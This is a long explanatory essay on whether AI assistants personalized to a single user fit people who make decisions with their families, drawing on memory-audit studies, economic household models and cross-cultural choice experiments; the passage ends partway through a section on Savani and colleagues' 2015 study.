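# Single-user personalization versus household and community principals in AI assistants

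## How AI assistants are personalized to one user

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for whoever has signed in. Most assistants adapt their answers to that person over time, using stored memories, instructions, history or a learned model of the person's preferences. This is called per-user personalization, and it saves people from explaining themselves again in every conversation. But people make many decisions about money, work, health and daily life with a family or community, whose other members usually have no part in the conversation. Does an assistant built around one person lead that person to see themselves more as a separate individual with private wants? And whom should it serve when people's wants depend on one another?

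Suppose a 24-year-old woman who lives with her parents asks her assistant whether to accept a job offer from a company in another city. Her family makes big decisions together. Her father expects a say, her mother will have views about the distance, and she would not sign a contract before the three of them had talked. She wants both the job and her father's agreement, and she may not know which she wants more. But she is the assistant's only account holder, and anything it has on record about her family came from her.

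### From the account to the answer

Personalization begins with the account, which ties conversations, settings and stored notes to one login. The account holder can add standing instructions, such as a request for short answers. *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, lists the other common methods: the history of the current conversation, a long-term memory that the system searches as needed, and further training of the model itself.

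When OpenAI added long-term memory to ChatGPT in April 2024, the system saved a note mainly after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip in July. A year later, the company added a background process that reviews past chats and writes notes unprompted. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a newer version, describes a memory drawn from many conversations at once, which users can inspect and correct on a summary page. Gemini and Claude also have persistent memory, according to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026).

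Users ask for very little of what these systems store. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries donated by ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, and found an explicit request behind only 4 percent of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that the system had created over 95 percent of entries without a request. Both studies searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember" or "store", so they will have missed some requests phrased in other ways, but probably too few to change the overall result. The assistant may therefore remember the job offer simply because the woman mentioned it.

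When she types her question, software picks out memories and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes sample prompts that describe the model as a personal assistant, introduce a list of memories about the user and give rules for using them. Under the milder rules, the model should use clearly relevant memories and leave out unrelated ones. A stricter version requires a personalized answer every time. The model should look for links to the user's background even in general factual questions, and drop a memory only if it is completely unrelated and would mislead. So a question about rents in the other city might get a plain answer about rents or an answer about her career plans, depending on which rules the developer put in the prompt.

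The remaining method changes the model rather than the prompt. Developers commonly train assistants by having people pick the better of two answers, training a "reward model" to predict those picks, and then training the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually pools the judgments of many raters, but a personalized one predicts the picks of one person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) compares three designs: feeding the user's context into a shared reward model, giving each user some parameters of their own, and training a starting point that adapts to a new user from a few examples. These methods are harder than prompting. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that per-person training needs a lot of data from each user, may overfit to that user's patterns and costs much more to run. In April 2026,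 the best reward model on the benchmark *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) picked the answer that suited the user 75.94 percent of the time.

The strongest recent defence of personalization is Gârbacea's (2026) *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats, a model trained on the pooled ratings becomes direct with everybody. Gârbacea also invokes Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to reward models, but the lesson remains that no way of pooling differing preferences is neutral. The argument compares one person with an average over strangers, and a family of three fits neither case.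 Family members know each other's preferences and can talk through a disagreement, unlike strangers in a ratings pool, but anyone combining their wishes into one answer would still have to choose whose wish gives way.

### What the system holds about her, and about her father

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, define personalized alignment as the conditional adaptation of a model's outputs to an individual user, and they give it a compact notation. A language model produces text one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word). The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

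p(w_1, …, w_T) = ∏ p(w_t | w_<t)

The symbol w_t stands for the next word and w_<t for all the text up to that point. Personalization adds a term for the user:

p(w_t | w_<t, U_i)

U_i is the information the system has about user i. A memory-based assistant writes part of U_i into the prompt as sentences, so in practice that part is included in w_<t, the tokens before the one being predicted. Per-person training instead uses U_i to adjust the model's parameters.

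U_i can include information about the user's state of mind, which Dash and colleagues found in 52 percent of memory entries. Of those entries, 73 percent (about 38 percent of the total) recorded a desire, a category that covers preferences, wishes and goals. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a more abstract U_i, a stable profile of the user's values based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which includes tradition, conformity and self-direction. For each question, the method selects the values that seem relevant. Across 1,501 scenarios in which values conflicted, this worked better than putting the whole profile in the prompt. Tradition could therefore rank high in the daughter's profile but not shape the advice about the job, if the method didn't select it for that question.

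U_i can also include other people, but as details about the user. Dash and colleagues quote an entry about a user who has felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, where the friends and family are included to describe the loneliness. One of OpenAI's examples of a preference is the instruction "don't bring up Stan again", which makes Stan a subject for ChatGPT to avoid. For the woman with the job offer, a memory might read "her father must agree before she accepts". A good assistant would raise this, but it is stored as a fact about her, on the same list as her diet. Her father did not write it and cannot correct it or add his reasons, and it disappears if she deletes it.

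A principal is a person or group that an assistant acts for and whose instructions it treats as authoritative. The daughter is a principal, but her father, whom the assistant may mention, is not.

The formula also allows the index to stand for a household, with U containing notes from all three members. The developer would then need a rule for conflicting notes, which the formula does not include. Kirk and colleagues remark that a model serving a small community would share many of the benefits and risks of a model serving one person. However, they list benefits and risks at only two levels, and a family falls between them. The individual level includes usefulness, autonomy, dependency and privacy, while the societal level includes inclusion and polarisation. They also do not assume that a user would endorse a personalized answer on reflection, which is relevant to the daughter.

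The record can also be wrong about her. In the health conversations that Zaman and Hoque studied, memory condensed passing complaints about symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. An assistant could similarly record one evening's irritation with her father as a standing wish to leave home, though a study of health conversations doesn't prove this. The record may also omit things that matter. Zaman and Hoque cite earlier work in which users in regions with strong family support for health kept to abstract, educational questions and left out their own symptoms. An assistant may therefore have the least information about matters that families handle among themselves.

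### Private and collective selves

Whether such a record misrepresents a person depends partly on what that person's wants are like. *Motivational Facets of the Self* (Breckler and Greenwald, 1986) restates a division between the private and collective self that Anthony Greenwald and Anthony Pratkanis proposed in 1984. The private self is a person's view of their own traits, feelings and wants, considered apart from other people and judged by internal standards of success. The collective self is a person's view of themselves as a member of a family, community or other group whose goals they have made their own. Breckler and Greenwald add a public self, concerned with gaining the approval of particular people, such as parents, without necessarily sharing their values.

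The distinction between the public and collective selves matters for the job offer. If the daughter consults her father only to avoid a quarrel, she wants his approval, and an assistant might reasonably help her see past that. If she wants the decision to be good for all three of them, that desire is as much her own as her desire for the job. The two motives can look identical from outside, and she may have both, since one achievement may satisfy all three selves. Breckler and Greenwald give a job promotion as an example.

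Triandis (1989), in *The Self and Social Behavior in Differing Cultural Contexts*, added that people draw on these aspects of the self with different probabilities in different social environments, and on the private self more often in individualistic cultures. Triandis was writing about cultures and child-rearing, not AI assistants. But if surroundings can affect which aspect of the self people draw on, it is reasonable to ask whether an assistant they consult every day can too.

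The better-known terms, independent and interdependent self-construal, come from Markus and Kitayama's *Culture and the Self* (1991). People with an independent self-construal see themselves mainly as separate from others and explain their behaviour by their own thoughts and feelings. People with an interdependent self-construal see themselves mainly through their relationships and roles. They also have their own opinions and abilities, but these become secondary when an action involves people who matter to them. According to Markus and Kitayama, the most elaborate self-knowledge in an independent person's memory is about desires, preferences, attributes and abilities that hold across situations. A list of ChatGPT memories has much the same form, with one person as the subject of every sentence. The similarity is suggestive, but by itself it isn't evidence that the list changes anyone.

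Independent and interdependent construals of the self do not divide cleanly between the West and everywhere else. Markus and Kitayama called the two construals general tendencies, and thought their description of Americans might fit white, middle-class men best. Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the ‘East–West’ Dichotomy*, surveyed 2,924 students in 16 nations and then 7,279 adults in 33. They needed seven dimensions to describe the results, because cultural groups were independent in some ways and interdependent in others. *Aging Resources and Vulnerability Across Targets* reports on 162 Israeli and 175 Japanese residents of assisted living. Both groups scored higher on independence than on interdependence (4.95 against 4.13 in Israel, 4.78 against 4.48 in Japan), and the countries differed reliably only on interdependence. People in assisted living are hardly typical of either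 country, but the result is a reason not to infer a person's construal from nationality. *Understanding stress from a cultural perspective* emphasizes that both construals can exist in one person and shift with the context. The daughter may choose her clothes and friends without considering her parents and still regard a move to another city as the family's business.

### Three claims that need different evidence

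The worry about single-user personalization contains three separate claims.

The audit by Dash and colleagues supports part of the descriptive claim that assistants record one person's wants, since desires dominate the psychological entries. But its categories sort entries by type of mental state (emotions, beliefs, intentions and so on), so "desires" includes both a wish to make one's parents proud and a wish for a higher salary. A proper test would have coders mark whether each entry concerns a want considered without reference to other people, a want on someone else's behalf, or a decision that several people share. It would also compare the entries with the conversations behind them, because the record will cover only the user if she talks only about herself.

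The causal claim is that this kind of record makes people think and act more on separate wants. Entrenchment is a lasting increase in this tendency caused by the assistant. Showing it would take a randomized trial over months, comparing people whose assistant stores only personal preferences, people whose assistant also stores family commitments, and people whose assistant has no memory. Researchers would track whom participants consulted and what they chose, then check again after the assistant was removed. The group without memory matters because an unpersonalized assistant may already lean towards one culture's habits. Kirk and colleagues recall that WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, favoured Western and American reference points when asked what a wedding looks like. With such an assistant, a stored note about the father could make the advice to the daughter more family-minded. Psychology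 offers evidence on a possible mechanism. Ybarra and Trafimow (1998), in *How Priming the Private Self or Collective Self Affects the Relative Weights*, tested whether bringing one self or the other to mind changes how much people's own attitudes count against what others expect of them. Such experiments use a brief prompt, which is very different from years of daily use.

The normative claim is that a household or community should be a principal. No measurement can settle this, because it depends on who has authority over a decision, who may speak for a family, and what happens to a member who disagrees. Some facts are still relevant, such as whether family members want such an assistant, whether joint decisions give the weaker members any weight, and whether a model can serve several people competently. The normative claim also doesn't depend on whether the causal one is true. Even if an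 assistant left the daughter's outlook unchanged, her father could fairly complain that it gave advice about his household after hearing only one side. If it instead made her readier to act on her own wants, many people would consider that an improvement if she had only ever asked his permission out of fear.

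## Economic theory of interdependent wants and its tests on household spending

The daughter wants her father to agree, so her wish is partly about him. Economists call preferences interdependent when what one person wants depends on what other people want, get or feel. Such preferences make it easy to count the same person's interests twice. They may also give a close family what is in effect a single set of wants, which an assistant could learn and act on. Economists have tested whether families behave this way, mostly by looking at what they buy.

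### Caring about someone, obeying them and controlling them

Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker’s Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, defines the main types of preference for a husband and wife, and the definitions carry over to a daughter (d) and her father (f). Let Y_d stand for everything she gets out of a decision and Y_f for everything he gets. If she is egoistic, only her own part counts:

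U_d = u_d(Y_d)

If she has what Pollak calls deferential preferences, she also cares how well her father does by his own standards:

U_d = W[u_d(Y_d), u_f(Y_f)]

W is a rule that turns the two numbers into one, such as a weighted sum. With nondeferential preferences, she has her own views about what Y_f should contain. In Pollak's example, a wife wants her husband to go jogging because it is good for him, but he would rather watch television. Parents have such preferences if they will pay for college or a deposit on a house but not for a Mercedes.

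In the deferential formula the daughter cares about her father's own payoff, u_f. She might instead care about his overall happiness, which may itself depend on hers, and then the definitions run in a circle:

U_d = u_d + a·U_f

U_f = u_f + b·U_d

Putting the father's line into the daughter's gives

U_d = (u_d + a·u_f) / (1 − ab)

which works as long as ab is less than 1. If a and b are both one half, dividing by 0.75 raises all her numbers by a third. Her ranking of the options stays the same, but her wants now look stronger, and they would count for more if someone added them to other people's.

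None of these formulas covers the wish to do what someone expects, which depends on what the father wants her to do rather than on how he fares. These motives lead to different behavior when the facts change. Suppose the daughter learns that her father would be just as happy if she left. If she cares only about his welfare, she is free to leave. If she wants to meet his expectations, she will hesitate as long as he objects. If he wants to control where she lives, he will keep objecting even when he knows that she would be happier in the other city.

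Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, further distinguished sympathy from commitment. The daughter acts from sympathy if her mother's loneliness would make her unhappy too, so that staying partly serves her own welfare. She acts from commitment if she expects to be worse off at home but stays because she thinks it right. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, finds two kinds of sympathy in Sen's essay, one that is only a feeling and one that moves a person to act, so the daughter could also feel for her mother and still take the job. Sen argued, against standard theory, that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, "of which personal welfare may be just one" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012). A system that learns preferences from choices will therefore misread commitment, recording that the daughter likes living at home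 when she stays out of duty.

### The job offer in numbers

Suppose someone could measure on a common scale what each family member would get out of the decision for themselves. No such scale exists, but assuming one makes the double counting easy to see.

| | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter's own payoff | 10 | 4 |
| Mother's own payoff | 2 | 6 |
| Father's own payoff | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of own payoffs | 15 | 14 |
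| Daughter's full preference, counting half of each parent's payoff | 12.5 | 9 |
| Her full preference plus the parents' own payoffs | 17.5 | 19 |

The family's summed payoffs are slightly higher if the daughter goes, at 15 against 14. She also cares about her parents, and counts each of their payoffs at half the value of her own. Going is then worth 10 + ½(2 + 3) = 12.5 to her and staying 4 + ½(6 + 4) = 9, so she still wants to go. But if a system takes her full preference and adds the parents' payoffs to it, staying wins by 19 to 17.5. Her concern for her parents reverses the result against her own preference, because the system counts their payoffs one and a half times, once directly and half again through her.

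If the daughter gives each parent's payoff a weight of w, going is worth 10 + 5w to her and staying is worth 4 + 10w. She prefers to stay only if w is above 1.2, which means she cares more about each parent's payoff than about her own. The faulty sum compares 15 + 5w with 14 + 10w, so it favours staying once w passes 0.2. For any weight between 0.2 and 1.2, the daughter wants to go and the plain payoffs favour going, but the sum of what everyone says they want favours staying.

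The error comes from uneven concern. If all three counted half of each other's payoffs, each person's payoff would be counted twice, and the totals would be 30 for going and 28 for staying, the same result as before. Concern is rarely so even in a real family, so adding up stated wants penalizes whoever is most considerate. Fear would also distort the sum. If the daughter cares nothing for her parents' payoffs but dreads defying her father, she stays only if the dread outweighs 6 points, and none of those points measures a benefit to him.

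The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related objection to utilitarian politics in the 1970s. He separated personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. If people who never swim vote for a public pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers benefit from their admirers' votes as well as their own. Dworkin thought a fair count should leave external preferences out. That would remove the daughter's concern for her parents from the family's sum, and it might remove part of her mother's score. If two of the mother's six points for staying come from a belief that young women shouldn't live alone, rather than from the company she would lose, the plain sum becomes 15 to 12.

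An assistant that advises only the daughter should learn her full preference, since her parents' interests enter the advice only through her. If it adds up scores for the whole household, it needs her own payoff, and should ask "How good would this be for you, leaving your parents aside?" separately from "What would you choose, all things considered?" People mix the two answers in ordinary conversation, and a memory such as "wants to stay near her parents" could record either. The same ambiguity would affect any rule for combining people's ratings, not just a sum. However, a system that left out her concern for others everywhere would miss her wish that the three of them decide together, which isn't a payoff to any one of them.

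A household assistant can run into trouble when people have preferences about each other's lives, even if it doesn't add those preferences up as numbers. Sen proved the underlying result, known as the liberal paradox, in 1970. As Pollak summarizes it, no way of ranking options for a group can accept every possible set of individual preferences, follow unanimous preferences, and let individuals decide purely personal matters. Sen's example, adapted here to a father and daughter, involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The father would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than have his daughter read it. The daughter would most like her father to read it, because she thinks it would do him good, but would rather read it herself than have nobody read it.

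If what each person reads is their own business, "nobody reads it" must rank above "he reads it", because he doesn't want to read it, and "she reads it" must rank above "nobody reads it", because she wants to. But both of them prefer "he reads it" to "she reads it". The ranking is circular, so any recommendation from an assistant would break one of the rules. If father and daughter each cared only about their own reading, she would read the book and the circle would disappear. The job differs from the novel because her parents would lose her company and perhaps her help. Their preferences are therefore partly about their own lives, and the family may well disagree about whether the decision is purely personal.

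### Families with one set of wants

For much of the twentieth century, economists avoided these difficulties by using the unitary household model, which treats a household as if it were one person with one set of preferences and one budget. Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1956 that a family's purchases will look like one person's only under restrictive conditions. A family can meet them by agreeing on how much each member's welfare should count and moving income between members whenever prices or earnings change.

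Gary Becker took a different approach in 1974. In his model one member of the family, the head, has deferential preferences and gives money to the others, who may be entirely selfish. Suppose a father earns 60 and his daughter 20, and he always gives her enough to leave them with 40 each. If she made 5 more for herself in a way that cost him 15, the family would have 70 in all, he would cut his gift, and each would end up with 35. So even a selfish daughter will want the family's total to be as large as possible. Becker called this the rotten kid theorem. If it holds, the family acts as though it were maximizing the head's utility, and an outsider could treat the head's wishes as the family's.

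It holds only under narrow conditions, as Becker came to accept. The parent must already be giving the child money and must choose after the child does. There can be only one period, and people must be able to buy and sell everything they care about. The job offer fails the last condition, because no payment from the daughter can replace the evenings her mother would have spent with her. An "altruistic" head also doesn't guarantee much for the others. Pollak notes that Becker's definition lets the head put almost all the weight on himself, and that the head gets the outcome he likes best because the model's rules give him the power to impose it.

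*A Survey of Theories of the Family* (Bergstrom, 1995) gives an example of why a household sometimes can't choose what to buy without deciding whose welfare comes first. Two people have $3. They can spend it all on private goods, or spend $2 on something they share, such as heating. The shared good doubles what the first person gets from each remaining dollar and quadruples what the second gets. If they skip it, either person could reach a utility of 3 by taking all the money. If they buy it, the first could reach at most 2, but the second could reach 4. An outcome is efficient when nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Buying the good is therefore efficient when the second person gets most of the benefit, and skipping it is efficient when the first person does. An assistant told to do whatever is best for the household could not decide whether to buy the good until it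 knew whose welfare had priority.

### Families that bargain

Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown in 1980, and Marjorie McElroy and Mary Horney in 1981, replaced Becker's head with two spouses who bargain. Each has a fallback, the utility they would have if they failed to agree, which in these models usually means divorce. The standard solution, due to John Nash, picks the outcome that makes this product as large as possible:

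(U_h − T_h) × (U_w − T_w)

U is what each spouse gets from the agreement, and T is their fallback without it. When the spouses can divide the benefits freely, each gets their fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are covered.

The same arithmetic applies to a father and daughter with 10 units to share. If her fallback is 2 and his is 4, she gets 4 and he gets 6. If a job offer then raises her fallback to 4, they get 5 each, even if she turns the job down. An assistant that found her an affordable room in the other city could have a similar effect, even if she never rented it.

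Shelly Lundberg and Pollak argued in 1993 that divorce is too drastic to be the threat behind everyday disagreements. In their "separate spheres" model, spouses who can't agree stay married but stop cooperating, and each handles their customary tasks with their own money. If divorce is the threat, better support for divorced women will shift spending towards wives who never divorce. If an uncooperative marriage is the threat, spending also depends on which spouse receives the money now.

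Lundberg and Pollak's later work (2001) comes closer to the daughter's problem. A couple must choose between two cities, one of which would give the husband more bargaining power in future, while the other would give the wife more. Neither can make a binding promise not to use that power, so they may split up even though both would have preferred some arrangement in one of the cities. A father might likewise resist a move that would be good for everyone this year because he expects to have less say in his daughter's life afterwards. This extension to parents is a guess. When Pollak reviewed the field in 2002, economists had done very little work on bargaining between parents and young adult children, apart from McElroy's study of when children leave home.

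Pierre-André Chiappori's collective household model, from 1988, makes fewer assumptions about how families reach a decision. Household members have separate preferences and reach efficient joint decisions, in which each has some weight. Attanasio and Lechene (2013), in *Efficient responses to targeted cash transfers*, write the model for two adults, A and B, who maximize

μ(z)·v_A + (1 − μ(z))·v_B

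within their budget. The v terms are the two adults' utilities and μ is the weight on A's. The weight can depend on prices and total spending, and also on z, which stands for anything that changes who has more say without changing what either person likes or what the household can afford. Economists call these z variables distribution factors. In the unitary model, μ is fixed.

In the job case, if the daughter's, mother's and father's payoffs have weights a, b and c, the family favours going when 6a is greater than 4b + c. With equal weights, it favours going, as it did under the plain sum. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, it favours staying, by 2.2 to 1.8. Both decisions are Pareto efficient, because switching from either one to the other would make at least one member worse off.

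### Who receives the money

Economists can test these models by observing whether a family's purchases change when income shifts from one spouse to the other. In the unitary model, all household income is pooled, so it should make no difference who receives it. If a government takes £10 a week from a husband and gives it to his wife, the family should buy exactly what it bought before. In the bargaining and collective models, the transfer can change what the family buys.

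Families in which wives earn more also differ in other ways from families in which they earn less, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the wife's income. A mother with unusual energy, for example, might both have more money of her own and raise healthier children. Researchers therefore looked for cases in which a government had changed who received the money.

The best-known case is a British reform of the late 1970s. The old system of child support worked partly through the income tax, and so raised the take-home pay of the main earner, usually the father. The new child benefit went to mothers whatever the family's income, typically as cash from the post office. In a 1997 paper, Lundberg, Pollak and Terence Wales compared spending on clothing in 1973–76 and 1980–90, holding families' total spending constant. Clothing was one of the few purchases in the official expenditure survey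 that they could assign to men, women or children. Spending on women's and children's clothing rose substantially relative to men's, which shouldn't happen if families pool their income.

Clothing habits might have been changing anyway. Fisher (2014), in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption*, describes how Julie Hotchkiss tested this by comparing parents with childless couples, whom the reform did not affect. The difference between the two groups in how the ratio of women's to men's clothing changed was not statistically significant. That weakens the result for women's clothing, but childless couples are not much use as a comparison for children's clothing. Jennifer Ward-Batts then extended the analysis to more goods. The shares of spending on toys, pocket money, restaurant meals and takeaways rose, and the share on cigars,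 pipe tobacco and snuff fell. Similar shifts did not appear among childless couples, which answers a good part of Hotchkiss's objection. The reform also replaced tax relief with cash payments, so some of the effect may come from the form of the money rather than from who held it.

Fisher's own study concerns a later British reform. Until April 2003, one tax credit for low-income families usually came with the main earner's wages. After that, the part for children went to their main carer. Fisher compared low-income couples with middle-income couples, whom the change affected less. Spending rose on toys, games and musical instruments and fell on gambling. The strongest effects were on things the whole family uses, with more spending on the home and less on holidays, so it is hard to say whether children gained overall. The result still counts against pooling, and it comes from a richer and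 more equal society than 1970s Britain. Some theorists had expected that in such a society it would no longer matter who received the money.

Duflo (2003), in *Grandmothers and Granddaughters*, studied households more like the daughter's, with three generations under one roof. As apartheid ended, South Africa raised the old-age pensions of Black citizens to the level paid to whites. By 1993 the pension was 370 rand a month, about twice the median income per person in rural areas. Women could claim it from age 60 and men from 65. Duflo used a survey of 9,000 households that recorded young children's height and weight to compare children who lived with someone old enough for the pension with children who lived with someone slightly too young for it.

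Pensions received by women raised girls' weight for height by 1.19 standard deviations. The estimate for boys was about half as large and not statistically significant. Pensions received by men had no detectable effect on either. Results for height for age, which reflects nutrition over a child's whole life, were similar, with women's pensions producing a gain of 1.16 standard deviations among the youngest girls. Most of the gain in girls' weight came from pensions paid to the mother's mother. Duflo also considered whether families saved men's pensions because they saw them as short-lived income, since men claim later and die earlier. If anything, households saved less out of men's pensions than out of women's.

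The contrast between women and men is less certain than these figures suggest. When Duflo compared how an eligible woman and an eligible man affected girls' weight, the difference had a p-value of 0.11, above the usual cutoff for significance. The pension may also have changed who lived with whom. Hamoudi and Thomas, in *Endogenous Coresidence and Program Incidence*, found that pensioners were more likely to live with adults who were shorter and less educated, traits a pension can't change in adults. Duflo had tried to guard against this by looking at whether a child had a living elderly grandparent, even one who lived elsewhere. Measured this way, the estimated effect on the height of the youngest girls fell from 0.71 to 0.40 standard deviations and was significant only at the 15 percent level. Some of that drop was expected because many of these grandparents lived elsewhere, but the evidence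 is still much weaker than the main estimate suggests.

The Mexican evidence avoids much of this, because the order in which villages got the money was random. PROGRESA, a programme that began in 1997, paid mothers in poor rural families if their children went to school and to health checks. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 started in June 1998 and 186 in late 1999. Payments were about 20 percent of household income. Attanasio and Lechene used 14,464 observations of eligible households with at most two adults, from October 1998 and May 1999.

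Families usually spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer. By May 1999, spending in the programme villages was about 16 percent higher than in the others, but food still took up about 80 percent of spending in both. Attanasio and Lechene suspected that food's share held steady because women now held the money. To test this, they needed a second distribution factor, and they used the number of relatives each spouse had nearby. They reasoned that a wife with more relatives nearby than her husband would have more say at home. They could identify brothers and sisters from a full list of inhabitants because people in these villages carry a Spanish surname from each parent.

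In a unitary household, neither the programme nor the relatives should affect how a family divides its food budget once total food spending, prices and household make-up are held constant. Both affected the shares of three of the five food groups. With total food spending constant, the programme raised the share of starches by 3.5 percentage points and lowered the share of meat, fish and dairy by 1.9, which helps explain why diets changed so little as families got richer. A model without these two factors, fitted to the villages still waiting for the programme, predicted that the programme would cut the share of starches by 6.4 points by May 1999. The model with both factors predicted a fall of 1.9 points, and the actual fall was 2.3.

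The collective model predicts that if the programme and the relatives matter only because they change the weight μ, the ratio of their effects must be the same for every food. The estimates come fairly close. The programme's effect was about 2.3 times that of the relatives for starches, 1.7 times for fruit and vegetables and 2.1 times for meat, fish and dairy, in the opposite direction each time. A formal test did not reject the model, but the margin of error for fruit and vegetables grew fifteenfold, so the test could easily have missed a real violation. De Rock, Potoms and Tommasi (2022), in *Household Responses to Cash Transfers*, ran a similar test on the same programme. Households passed it six months after the programme began and failed it at twelve months. The Mexican data therefore give good reason to reject a single household utility, but leave open whether families decide efficiently.

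Fisher mentions contrary work on Brazil by Braido, Olinto and Perrone, which found no sign of gender bias in how households divide their resources. Even a finding that it makes no difference who receives the money wouldn't prove that a family has one set of wants. *Distributional Effects in Household Models*, by Browning, Chiappori and Lechene, shows that two partners who don't cooperate can respond to small transfers as if they pooled their income, as long as both contribute to the same shared good.

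### The household as a single principal

These tests make it hard to treat a household as one principal with one set of wants. A family's purchases depend partly on who holds the money, so they are an unreliable guide to what the family as a whole prefers. If a shopping assistant had learned a British family's tastes from its receipts in 1975, those learned tastes would have partly reflected the father's share of power. After the reform, the assistant might have treated the increased spending on children's clothes as a departure from what the family wanted.

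The Women's Budget Group's *Distribution of Money* (2021) describes how Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit, treats a couple as one unit and so assumes that they share their income. This assumption can hide poverty within a household that isn't poor overall, and sometimes financial abuse. The group cites a 2010 European study in which about 30 percent of couples did not fully pool their incomes. A household assistant that accepted instructions from whoever spoke for the family would similarly assume that its members share their decisions.

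A collective household could still be a principal of a kind. An assistant could record each member's wants separately, ask each member directly, and weigh the wants by a rule that all members could see. The spending studies can help estimate the weights families use now, but not the weights they should use. An assistant that copied the weights implied by past behaviour would preserve any imbalance in them.

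If money in one person's hands can change what a family does, perhaps advice to one person can too. An assistant that works only for the daughter might help her find alternatives, prepare her case and bargain harder, which would act much like a distribution factor in her favour. This is conjecture, because the studies are about cash, most concern couples with young children, and none follows an adult daughter deciding whether to leave home.

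## Experiments and surveys on deciding alone or with family

The spending studies looked at what whole households bought, so they can't show how one person weighs their own likes against other considerations. Psychologists have tested this more directly by asking people what they like, letting them choose, and checking whether the two match. An assistant can learn what someone wants from their choices if the two nearly always match, but if they often differ, its record will contain errors, and there may be more for some people than for others.

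### Liking a pen and taking it

Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, ran six studies with college students in Mumbai and northern California. They picked two groups with similar lives. The Mumbai students were middle class or richer, watched MTV and Hollywood films, and had money to spend on clothes and music, so unfamiliarity with shopping would not explain a difference between the groups. The table gives the results, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

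| Study | Students (Mumbai, California) | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 88 | Rate 72 items, one at a time | No reliable difference in speed: 1.75 seconds in Mumbai, 1.65 in California |
| 2A | 90, 86 | Choose one of four items, 36 times | Mumbai slower, 4.25 seconds against 3.79 (d = 0.37) |
| 2B | 59, none | Choose a pair of shoes, or find the pair without laces | Choosing took longer, 3.76 seconds against 2.73 (d = 0.69) |
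| 3 | 30, 30 | Rate items, then make imaginary choices among them | Top-rated item chosen 63 percent of the time in Mumbai, 73 percent in California (d = 0.90) |
| 4 | 60, 49 | Rate five pens, then keep one | 62 percent in Mumbai took their top-rated pen, 84 percent in California (φ = 0.24) |
| 5 | 97, 68 | Keep a chosen pen, or lose it and get another | Californians liked the replacement less (d = 1.01), Mumbai students did not |
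| 6 | 47, 59 | Choose a pen, or receive one | Californians liked chosen pens more (d = 0.77), Mumbai students did not |

The fourth study is the most convincing, because the students kept a real pen and had rated each of the five pens on six questions. (φ is a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes, and 0.24 is fairly modest.) The Mumbai students separated the pens more sharply in their ratings than the Californians did, so vague preferences don't explain the gap. In a follow-up with 102 Indian students, 67 percent took their favourite, and what they thought a pen cost had no effect on whether they took it, so modesty about taking the most expensive pen doesn't explain the gap either.

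Study 2B is weaker. It was meant to rule out that the Mumbai students were simply slow at any task with several items on the screen, but anybody would find it easier to spot a missing shoelace than to compare four pairs of shoes, and no Californians took part. In the fifth study, a clerical error gave the two groups different rating scales. The error matters less because the main comparison is within each group, and the sixth study found the same pattern using a single scale.

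Savani and colleagues explain the results with two models of agency, or shared ideas about how a good person acts. In the disjoint model, which they think prevails among middle-class North Americans, people choose freely from their own preferences and goals, and good actions are independent of others. In the conjoint model, which they attribute to Indian settings, good actions respond to other people's expectations and to one's roles, and may require holding back a preference. Someone who does this is still exercising agency. They quote the psychologist Joan Miller, who describes people "freely acting to meet the perceived requirements of duty", which is close to what Sen called commitment. If the daughter turns down the job because her father objects, she may think she acted well, even if an observer with a disjoint model thinks she failed to act on her wishes.

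The experiments don't show that the Mumbai students passed over their favourite pens with their families in mind. Savani and colleagues tried five times to strengthen the link between liking and choosing by making the situation more social. They had students circle "I" or "we" in a story, describe a friend's preferences, choose while a friend watched, choose alongside a friend, or choose for one. None of this made a detectable difference. In other work by the same group, practicality predicted Indians' choices better than it predicted Americans', and Indian women chose different clothes when reminded of what friends and family expected. So usefulness, other people's expectations, a habit of restraint or some mixture could explain the students' choices. Savani and colleagues limit their conclusions to everyday purchases and specifically exclude careers and marriage, so the conclusions don't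 cover the job offer.

### Watched by a drawing

In *When Norms Loom Larger Than the Self*, Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues (2015) first tested whether Indians have a stronger norm than Americans against choosing by personal preference alone. They had 98 Americans and 90 Indians read about Rita, a young professional. In one version, Rita chose clothes, food and music only by what she liked. In the other, she also considered what was practical and how people would view her choices. Participants then guessed how most people in their society would see her. In both countries, they expected people to view the second Rita more favorably (6.00 versus 5.54 on a seven-point scale), and the gap was about the same size in each. Both societies thus seem to have a norm against choosing by one's own preference alone. The norm is mild, though, because even the first Rita scored well above the midpoint.

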